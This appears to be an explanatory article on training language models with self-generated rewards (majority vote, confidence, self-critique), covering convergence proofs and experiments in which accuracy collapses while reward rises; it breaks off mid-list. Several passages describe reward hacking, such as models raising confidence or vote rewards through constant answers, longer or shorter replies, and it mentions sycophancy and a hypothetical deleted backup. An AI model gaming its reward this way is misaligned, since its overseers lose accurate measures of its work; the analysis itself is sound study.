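# Predicting the final behaviour of systems trained on reinforcement signals they generate themselves

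## What is a self-generated reinforcement signal, and what counts as final behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the classic cases, the score depends on an outside result, such as whether a chess program wins or a robot reaches the door. A self-generated reinforcement signal is a score that the system computes from its own outputs, probabilities, judgements or predictions, with no outside check of whether they are right. For example, a language model might get a high reward for answering confidently, for giving its most frequent answer, or for giving an answer that it then grades highly itself.

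Self-generated signals attract interest largely because the alternative requires people to write answer keys and tests. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable keys become hard to obtain once models reach or pass expert level in a field. But without an outside check, it is much harder to forecast what the system will do after training.

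### One training step

Suppose a training program asks a language model "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. The right answer is 408. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose words. In practice, this is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The policy gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different replies. Each complete attempt at the question is called a rollout. In this example, four rollouts end in 398, three in 408 and one in 418.

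With an answer key, the three correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts these rewards into an "advantage" for each rollout. In the notation of Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field, it is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

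where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Here the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update shifts the weights so that the words in the correct rollouts become likelier and the words in the wrong ones less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of questions.

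Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is defined as $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. If the answer frequencies in the eight rollouts match the policy's probabilities, its entropy on this question is about 1.4 bits. A policy that always gave the same answer would have zero entropy. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. If training raised the probability of 398 to 90 per cent and left each of the other answers at 5 per cent, entropy would fall to about 0.57 bits, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old would be about 0.55 bits. Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

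The outcome also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as which eight rollouts the model samples. With another seed, 408 might have appeared four times and 398 three times.

Some methods train on comparisons between rollouts instead of scoring each one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to the same question, one of them marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Using pairs does not determine who marks them. Yang and colleagues note that the pairs may come from people, a reusable judge or the model's own comparisons.

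### Where the reward can come from

If a majority vote replaces the answer key, the four rollouts that reach 398, the most common answer, get an advantage of +1, and all the others, including the three correct ones, get −1. The update increases the model's reward but makes it worse at this question. If most rollouts had reached 408, the same rule would have rewarded the correct answer without needing an answer key. This is reward by agreement. Some variants also poll the model on a rephrased version of the question, some group answers by meaning instead of exact match, and some compare the intermediate steps of the reasoning.

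Confidence is a different source, because a single rollout is enough to compute it. He and colleagues list five formulas. One of them, self-certainty, is a KL divergence averaged over the words of the rollout:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words in the rollout, $p_t$ the policy's probabilities for word $t$ given the question and everything written so far, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The reward is higher when the policy's probabilities are more sharply peaked. Other versions use negative entropy, the probability of the whole rollout, or the gap in probability between the two most likely words. None of these rewards uses the right answer. They can help only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct. Yang and colleagues draw these two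 conditions from earlier work on entropy as a reward.

A model can also judge its own work. The training program shows the model its answers, prompts it to pick the better one or grade each, and uses the reply as the reward. This method can be applied to essays and advice, which have no final number to vote on.

Tasks that the model sets itself fit this category slightly awkwardly, since a task is not a reward. Yang and colleagues distinguish where the feedback comes from and who chooses the problems, though in practice systems often combine self-generated tasks with self-generated feedback. In R-Zero, one model proposes problems and gets the highest reward when the model that solves them is about 50 per cent sure of its answers, while the solver learns from majority votes. In Absolute Zero, the model invents programming tasks, but a Python interpreter runs the code, so the check on the answers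 is external.

Curiosity rewards, the oldest of these signals, go to actions whose results are new or surprising. Psychologists had studied exploration as a drive since the 1950s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an influential computational version in the early 1990s. Roboticists adopted the idea for machines with no current task. Curiosity rewards tend to send a learner towards what it cannot yet predict, whereas confidence rewards concentrate probability on what it already does.

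The choice of signal can change which places an agent learns to value. In 2020, *Reflexive Reinforcement Learning*, by Lyons and Herrmann, described a simulated agent placed in walled arenas with no goal. The agent's learned values were highest in open space, far from walls, when the reward was entropy, and highest at the edges when the reward was contact with walls, a simple stand-in for reducing prediction error. In all such methods, the paper notes, the reward refers back to values the learner built from that same reward, and it warns that this feedback can make the values diverge.

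Researchers applied the idea to language models later. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), one model generated several answers, scored them, and then trained on pairs made of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, added a step to evaluate the scoring itself. Reasoning methods with rewards based on a model's confidence, or on a majority vote among its answers, followed in 2025.

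### External and mixed signals

An external signal depends on something that the learner's own state does not determine, such as a known answer, the result of running a program, or the verdict of a proof checker like Lean, which mechanically verifies each step of a mathematical proof. He et al. stress that a compiler does not get worse at its job as the model improves. An external signal can still be wrong. Tests can be incomplete, and a policy can pass them without doing what their writers wanted. A gain in performance does not prove that the reward was measuring the right thing either, since even random rewards have improved some models in some settings.

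Many real systems combine the two. A model may judge itself by principles that people wrote, in which case the criteria come from outside and their application from inside. It may run its own code before answering, but this makes the reward external only if the result of the run decides the score. Other methods reward reasoning that raises the policy's own probability of a known answer, which puts an outside target inside an inside measurement. The method in *AudioRSI* (2026), for models that reason about sound, simply adds the two parts:

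$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ checks the result against a target. $R_{\text{self-critique}}$ is a rollout's average score in pairwise comparisons with the other rollouts, judged by a copy of the policy. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the self-critique counts.

The line between self-generated and external signals is open to dispute. He et al. classify self-verification as external, arguing that checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. But if the model does the checking, a change in the model can still change the result, which seems more important for forecasting.

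### What developers disclose

The clearest evidence that large models train on self-judged rewards comes from two Chinese developers that publish their methods. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes external checks for mathematics, logic and programming, and a self-critique reward for creative writing and open-ended questions. For the self-critique reward, the model ranks its own responses in pairs against written rubrics, a mechanism the Kimi website describes as one in which "the model acts as its own critic". Some rubrics set out core values, some aim to prevent reward hacking (scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure), and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular contexts. Certain rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against "its internal priors", so the rubrics do not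 determine every ranking. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during training on tasks with checkable answers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merged the two roles more fully. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaced the usual separate reward model with the policy network itself, which acted as the judge, with rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Reinforcement learning then trained the judging and the answering together. Rules and test cases still scored the tasks that were easy to check. DeepSeek trained specialist models for separate domains this way, then used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others, in place of a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. Any quirk that self-judging produced would therefore reach the released models partly by imitation.

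Developers of closed models disclose less. For Grok 4.1, xAI used "frontier agentic reasoning models" to score style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. That phrase could cover Grok itself, other models or both. At Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays "a crucial role" in training. This identifies the source of the criteria but not the model that applies them. The list of authors includes "several Claude models", so the criteria are not purely human. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GPT-5.6's training data and methods as undisclosed.

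It seems safe to conclude that at least two very large models trained partly on their own verdicts, alongside external checks and human-written rubrics. Neither developer's description of the method quantifies how much of the training relied on those verdicts, and neither describes confidence or majority vote as the reward for its flagship model. The evidence on those two signals comes largely from research on smaller models, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter model in He and colleagues' main experiments, and may not apply directly to systems like Kimi K2.

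### Four things one might want to predict

Final behaviour is what a system does after training stops or, if it keeps learning, what it settles into in use. People can want quite different things when they ask for a forecast of how, say, a coding assistant that learned partly from grades it gave its own work will behave.

A forecast of final behaviour might predict the trained system's average score, such as the share of a fixed set of problems it will solve. Averaging over many attempts cancels out much of the chance in single attempts. A forecast might instead predict whether a trait will increase or decrease. A trait is a measurable tendency, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This kind of forecast doesn't need to include the size of the change, but somebody has to think of the trait beforehand and find a way to measure it.

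Sycophancy can fall throughout training and still be present when training stops. Forecasting whether a trait will be present at the end therefore requires its starting level, the size of the change and some threshold for what counts as present.

Rare, specific acts are the hardest behaviour to predict. Suppose the assistant deletes a customer's only backup in one session out of 100,000. That lowers its average success rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to show up on any benchmark. Over ten million sessions, it would happen about a hundred times. Success at forecasting averages is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast such acts.

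What counts as final behaviour also depends on whether the system still learns after release. With a frozen system, the developer stops training, picks one saved version of the weights and releases that. The system's replies still vary with the input and with chance, but users get the same policy that testers examined. The developer's decision about when to stop still affects the final behaviour, because a run can improve for a while and then deteriorate.

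If a system keeps learning after release, a test before release measures only its starting behaviour. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, applies majority-vote rewards to unlabelled questions that the model receives after its ordinary training. The behaviour of such a system may eventually settle, but this isn't guaranteed. Some systems fall in between, such as agents whose weights are fixed but whose behaviour changes as they store notes or skills from earlier tasks.

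### A reward that moves with the policy

All reinforcement learning contains some feedback, because the policy determines which attempts there are to score. With an answer key, at least the scoring rule stays still: a rollout that ends in 408 earns 1 at the first step and at the ten-thousandth. He and colleagues write the majority-vote reward with a step number attached:

$$r_k(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}_k(Y_k)\big]$$

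Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a rollout, $Y_k$ the set of rollouts from the policy at step $k$, and $\text{maj}_k(Y_k)$ their most common answer. The reward is 1 if the rollout's answer matches $\text{maj}_k(Y_k)$ and 0 otherwise. When the policy changes, the rollouts change, and the answer that earns the reward may change with them. Self-certainty can also change with the policy, because its formula uses the policy's own probabilities. A self-judge's rewards can change too when an update alters the judge's weights.

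With an answer key, forecasters can rule out policies that would score badly, such as one that always answers 398, which scores zero. Under majority vote, that policy gets a perfect score, as does any other policy that always gives the same answer, whether 408 or 7. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the reward rule alone which of these policies training will reach, because that depends on where the policy starts and the path it takes.

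Developers can keep the standard fixed by freezing a copy of the judge, but according to Yang and colleagues, its feedback may then cover the policy's newer outputs poorly. A judge that keeps learning avoids this problem, but the standard changes again. In Kimi K2, Moonshot let the critic learn while tying its updates to tasks with external answers. Yang and colleagues warn that without such a tie, the policy and judge can adapt to the same errors, and wrong answers may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

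## What does the mathematics say about where such training ends?

Each majority-vote update makes the policy's most common answer even more common. For a single question, He et al. reduced this feedback to a formula that can be worked out by hand. The formula gives a definite endpoint as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote.

### The majority-vote update

The formula starts from the average reward minus the KL penalty, measured from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

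$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ means small steps. This problem has a well-known exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each rollout $y$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, the solution multiplies every rollout that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest alone before rescaling. If $p$ is the combined probability of the rollouts that end in the majority answer, one full update turns it into

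$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$, so their logarithm, the log-odds, rises by $1/\beta$ whatever the value of $p$.

If $\beta = 1$ and the favourite starts with a probability of 0.40, its odds are 0.67. One round multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72, giving odds of 1.81 and a probability of about 0.64. Two more rounds raise the probability to 0.83 and then 0.93.

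The same formula applies when training uses an answer key, except that the correct answer gets the boost instead of the most common one. With exact updates at $\beta = 1$, a correct answer that started at 1 per cent would pass 50 per cent in the fifth round. Under majority vote, an answer at 1 per cent almost never wins, so it loses probability round after round.

The gains add up because He and colleagues take the policy at the start of each round as the reference for that round. If developers kept the original policy as the reference throughout, the log-odds could rise by at most $1/\beta$ in total, and the favourite in the example would stop at 0.64. He and colleagues' default runs had no KL penalty to keep the policies close to their starting point.

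### The theorem and its assumptions

In practice, a training program takes one small step per round instead of jumping to $p'$. For this case, He and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every step. The remaining probability, $1-p$, is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step, or about 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. The policy therefore settles on the first majority answer, but it can still reach that answer in different ways, since rollouts that share the answer keep their original proportions to one another.

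As stated, the second assumption is too weak to guarantee the limit. Suppose the favourite's probability goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. It always rises and never overshoots the full update, but it never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. That condition guarantees the limit, but the stated rate holds only if every step covers the whole distance. If each step covers a fraction $\eta$, the doubt is eventually multiplied by about $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$ each step. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is 0.94 instead of 0.37, so training takes far longer to converge.

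It is doubtful that GRPO meets even the stronger condition near the end of training. Since GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, a unanimous group produces no update. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses the average movement for a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. If $p$ is now the probability of the correct answer and $C$ the number of correct rollouts out of $K$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\text{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

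where $\eta$ is here the learning rate. The square root is zero when all the rollouts agree, which happens more and more often as $p$ approaches 1. It follows that the doubt eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, and not by a constant factor. The limit survives but the geometric rate does not. The formula also has a less welcome consequence, which *Co-RL* proves as a proposition: a correct answer that starts below one half keeps falling.

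He et al. tested their assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. They trained on one problem at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The favourite answers started with between 7 and 15 per cent of the probability and had between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps, and none lost its lead. On one problem the favourite's log-odds rose by about 0.13 per step up to step 15, by 0.47 per step for the next five steps, and by 0.13 per step after that. This fits the GRPO formula, in which the log-odds move fastest when the rollouts split evenly.

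These tests support the theorem where its first assumption is most likely to hold, because with 1,024 rollouts the vote almost always picks the policy's most probable answer. The group's main experiments, however, used eight rollouts per question, which the appendix describes as giving "reasonable stability".

### When the vote is close

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability 0.55 and answer B with probability 0.45, and the training program takes nine rollouts. B wins the vote if it appears at least five times, which has a probability of

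$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.45^{\,j}\,0.55^{\,9-j}\approx 0.38$$

If B wins, one full update at $\beta = 1$ raises its probability from 45 to 69 per cent, which gives it an 89 per cent chance of winning the next vote. If A wins that vote, the log-odds return exactly to their starting value. The process is a random walk in which each step is more likely to favour the answer that is ahead. Across all possible sequences of votes, B takes over permanently in about 36 per cent of runs, so the first vote largely decides the outcome.

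More rollouts make an upset less likely, though not as quickly as one might hope:

| Probability of the less likely answer | Rollouts per vote | Chance that it wins the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9 | 38% |
| 45% | 65 | 21% |
| 45% | 1,024 | less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | less than 0.1% |

Bringing the risk down to 1 per cent for the 55–45 split would take about 540 rollouts. Smaller updates also help, because the policy then goes through many votes before it settles on one answer. With nine rollouts and $\beta = 10$, it settles on B in about 16 per cent of runs instead of 36.

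*PowerFlow* (2026) contains a theorem for the case without this noise. The theorem replaces the single sampled vote with the average reward over all possible votes. If one answer starts out strictly ahead, the policy always converges to that answer. The theorem explicitly excludes training on sampled votes, which is what developers do in practice.

When a question has a clear favourite, a few dozen samples from the untrained policy are enough to forecast the endpoint. When the top answers are close, the outcome depends on chance even if the starting probabilities are known exactly, and a different random seed can reverse it. Over many questions, the number that end on the less likely answer is much more predictable. If 1,000 independent questions all had the 55–45 split, with nine rollouts and $\beta = 1$, roughly 360 would end on the less likely answer, give or take about 15, but no one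 could calculate from the starting policy which ones they would be.

### Rewards based on confidence

Confidence rewards also tend to concentrate probability, for slightly different reasons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number $\theta_a$ for each option $a$, and a probability for each option proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

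$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\,\Delta\theta_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the update tends to favour options that were already likely, so such an update lowers entropy.

When the reward is negative entropy, maximising the average reward minimises the policy's entropy. For self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues differentiate the reward and find that the change in an option's logit, $\Delta\theta_a$, is proportional to $\pi(a)-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of options. The update therefore raises the logits of options with probability above $1/m$ and lowers those of options below it. Starting from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one update with a step size of 1 gives about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17, and entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.41 bits.

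That calculation doesn't quite describe training with GRPO, which treats each rollout's reward as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. Self-certainty depends on the model's word probabilities before it picks a word. If replies are one word long, every rollout therefore gets the same reward and GRPO doesn't change the model. In longer replies, GRPO favours openings after which the model is sure how to continue. He et al. acknowledge that self-certainty needs its own analysis, and they offer only a proof sketch for the other confidence rewards.

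A third proposition in *No Free Lunch* covers a reward equal to a rollout's log-probability divided by its length. The proof assumes that this reward rises with the rollout's total probability, which is true if all rollouts are equally long but can fail otherwise. Suppose a one-word reply has a probability of 0.6 and a ten-word reply has a probability of 0.4. Their log-probabilities per word are about −0.51 and −0.09, so the less likely reply gets the higher reward, and a small update towards it raises entropy. The policy can therefore increase this reward by favouring longer replies, without becoming more decisive.

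The entropy propositions give a direction of travel for small steps. They don't identify the answer on which the policy will settle.

### A result that seems to point the other way

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for a model that repeatedly trains on its own judgements, and concludes that the influence of a poor start decays exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to conflict with the idea that training just amplifies the starting policy, in which case a model should not recover from a bad start.

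In this setting, the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and the model learns from $n$ pairs of its own responses in each round. With the stated objective, an exact update raises every probability to the power $1+\beta$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$ this means squaring, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Two more rounds raise the probability of the most likely response to about 0.87 and then 0.98. Each round doubles the logarithm of the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, so the lead grows by more each time, whereas under majority vote each round adds a constant to the log-odds.

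The papers use the symbol $\beta$ differently. In He and colleagues' objective it is the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means smaller changes to the policy. In the objective that Fu and colleagues state, the weight is $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means larger changes. Their appendix switches to the first convention, with an exponent of $1+1/\beta$. The two conventions agree only at $\beta = 1$, and the difference matters because the main theorem requires $\beta$ to be no more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 pairs, that limit is about 0.01. At that value, the stated objective gives an exponent of 1.01, which barely changes the policy, while the appendix gives 101, which puts almost all the policy's probability on its most likely output in one round. The proof relies on the appendix version.

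The main theorem bounds the share of questions on which the final model still lacks confidence:

$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{L+F_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}},\qquad L=\sqrt{1/c},\qquad F_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,1-T}}$$

Here $y_T^*$ is the model's most likely response after $T$ rounds, and $\delta$ is the amount of doubt allowed. The starting policy enters through $\kappa_0$, the average over questions of one divided by the probability of the model's top response. It is 1 when every top response has probability 1, and large when these probabilities are small. The lowest probability of any top response, across all questions and rounds, is $c$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely one. Constants and logarithmic factors are hidden by $\lesssim$.

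The term $F_T$ shrinks as $T$ grows, which is what Fu and colleagues mean by overcoming a poor start. They consider repetition necessary because they also show that, for some hard problems, no algorithm that takes a single self-rewarding step can bring the share of failures much below $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models.

But the fading term starts out no larger than $L$, the term that stays. This is because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting policy, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. Even infinitely many rounds can therefore at most halve the sum of the two terms. A starting policy with low confidence also makes $c$ small, which keeps the lasting term high however long training continues. Fu and colleagues give the number of rounds needed to suppress the effect of the start as roughly $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$. But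 $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, so this number is never positive, and the condition is met before training begins.

The bound is also very loose for all but short responses. If the most likely response is 100 words long and each word has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000027, and $L$ is at least 194. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless its lasting part, $L/(\gamma\delta\sqrt{n})$, is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that requires about 15 million pairs per round, before counting the hidden factors.

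A forecaster also cannot calculate $c$ and $\gamma$ from the starting policy alone, because they depend on what happens in every round. For the same reason, a forecaster cannot tell in advance whether the assumption by He and colleagues that the majority never changes will hold.

The apparent conflict between the two theorems mostly disappears because repeated training removes the model's initial uncertainty without changing which response is most likely. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so exact updates always end on the response that was most likely at the start. The proof by Fu and colleagues works the same way, by showing that each new policy puts most of its probability on the response the previous policy made most likely.

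The two rewards can still amplify different answers, so forecasters need to know what the reward measures as well as the policy's initial probabilities. In the 17 × 24 example, the policy might have three ways of writing out a solution that ends in 408, each with a probability of 0.2, and one that ends in 398, with a probability of 0.4. Exact updates on the majority-vote reward favour 408, the correct answer, because its total probability is 0.6. The log-probability reward favours the single most likely response, which ends in 398. Squaring the probabilities once raises 398's share to 57 per cent, a second squaring raises it to 84 per cent, and training ends on the wrong answer.

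### Stable and wrong

In Fu and colleagues' theorem, a failure means that the model gives its own top response too little probability. The definition doesn't mention correct answers, users or harmful outcomes. For example, if one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, and a second model has those two numbers reversed, both have the same $\kappa_0$ and margin. The theorem therefore gives them the same guarantee, even though exact training makes the first model always right and the second always wrong.

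*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answer would win a majority vote even when wrong, and the model would also score perfectly by Fu and colleagues' criterion, because it is always confident in its top response. The same is true of a model that always recommends the same lethal dose of a drug. The theorem guarantees that a model will be decisive, but not that its answers will be true or safe.

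Predicting whether a stable policy will be correct also requires knowing how often the starting policy's most probable answer is right. If training only made that answer certain on every question, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which it was correct. This can be much higher or lower than the accuracy of a single attempt before training. Suppose that the correct answer is the most probable on 60 of 100 questions, with a probability of 0.55, and that on the other 40 it has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer is the most probable. Accuracy rises from 41 per cent to 60. If the correct answer instead has a probability of 0.45 on 60 questions, just behind a single wrong answer, and 0.9 on the other 40, the same training rule also reaches a stable policy, but accuracy falls from 63 per cent to 40.

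*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a pattern in real training that fits this account of the gains. As training went on, votes became steadily more concentrated while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. Training changed the answers in single attempts more than it changed the results of the votes, so single attempts were catching up with the accuracy the vote already had.

The theorems of He and colleagues and of *PowerFlow* treat each question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every question. This sharing can reduce the effect of wrong votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compared majority-vote updates with answer-key updates for the same model. The majority vote gave 7.5 per cent of responses the wrong reward, but the errors on different questions pushed the weights in largely unrelated directions. On a measure where 1 means that both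 updates move the model in the same direction, the majority vote scored 0.997.

Shared weights can also spread damage from one question to others. He et al. sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, set the rewards by majority vote, and kept them fixed for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero, which no formula for a single question could have predicted.

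## What happened when language models were trained on their own signals for a long time?

In most long runs of ordinary majority-vote training, later votes have not corrected earlier mistakes, although the model takes a fresh vote at every step and so could in principle correct them. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes as fast as in training with an answer key, and then falls while the self-generated reward keeps rising. Nearly all the evidence for this pattern comes from mathematics and science problems, and from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

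### Early gains, later losses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. The problems came from DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition-style questions. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts per problem. A second run based rewards on the true answers instead.

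At first, the majority-vote run and the answer-key run improved at about the same rate on three sets of competition problems outside the training data. The majority-vote run peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, when its accuracy was roughly double its starting level and about three-quarters of what the answer-key run eventually reached. It then deteriorated badly, while the answer-key run kept improving slowly.

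The fall in accuracy coincided with a jump in the self-generated reward and in the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimiser was working as intended, since the model's answers agreed with one another more than ever. Repetition of the same problems can't explain the fall either, because accuracy peaked before the model had seen every DAPO problem once. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps. On MATH, an easier set with 12,000 training problems, the same model deteriorated only after more than two passes. A larger general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

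He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, the probability of the whole rollout, and two entropy-based rewards averaged over the rollout's words. They tuned the randomness of sampling, the number of problems per weight update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps. When they combined all the settings that had helped, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

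In the sweep, runs with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass of about 270 steps without collapsing. The formula for a single question does not easily explain this, because more rollouts make a vote more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that larger groups also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This weak effect is less surprising, because in the single-question formula such a penalty lets the log-odds rise by as much as 200, far more than a policy needs to become practically certain.

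The decline can start much sooner with confidence rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, using self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for fewer than 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in three models with self-certainty as the only reward. Validation accuracy fell to zero on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while self-certainty increased.

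The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, using majority vote as the reward. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

Step counts can mislead, because a step may contain 16 problems or 128. Counting the problems that each model had processed makes the runs easier to compare:

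| Run | Reward | Problems per step | What happened | Problems processed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three Qwen models | Confidence | 128 | Gains mostly over by step 20 | About 2,600 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | 16 | Peak at 400–600 steps | 6,400–9,600 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 64 | Collapse after about 500 steps | About 32,000, with many repeats |
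| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Majority vote | 64 | Collapse at about 1,000 steps | About 64,000, in four passes |

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In one of their runs, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, more than 80 per cent of the vote-based rewards were correct throughout. That share fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Runs with very small training sets also avoided collapse.

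Models with extra mathematical training are another partial exception. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math improve for as long as they trained it. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only model that benefited from majority voting and didn't later collapse, though training on self-certainty ruined its performance on mathematics after about 200 steps. But Shafayat and colleagues' model came from the same family, and it collapsed on DAPO. If a run stops before any decline, we can't tell whether the model is stable or would have declined later.

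### What changes in the answers

Some of the early improvement comes from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500 by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format. Before training, 260 answers were right and correctly formatted, and another 31 were right but badly formatted. After 20 steps, the counts were 288 and 1. The model's score rose by 28 problems, although its total number of right answers fell from 291 to 289.

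After 40 steps, 261 answers were right, all of them correctly formatted, so the score was back where it began. The paper reports 235 right answers at this point, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong ones. The model did lose ability, but less than the paper reports.

If much of the gain comes from better formatting, instruction-tuned models should gain little, because they have already learned to follow a format. Zhang and colleagues did find little benefit for such models. They also blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained the blends on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15 per cent of the instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, but a blend with 20 per cent hardly improved.

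Training also reduced the use of linking words such as "but", "wait" and "because". In Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reduction helps at first, because the model goes back and forth less and finishes within the length limit, but later hurts, because the model stops revising its first approach. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since in Qwen3-4B the frequency barely changed after step 20, roughly when accuracy began to decline.

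As training goes on, the form of the damage depends partly on the reward. He and colleagues describe three forms:

- **Ever shorter answers.** This happened when the reward was the probability of the whole rollout. Each extra word lowers that probability, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.
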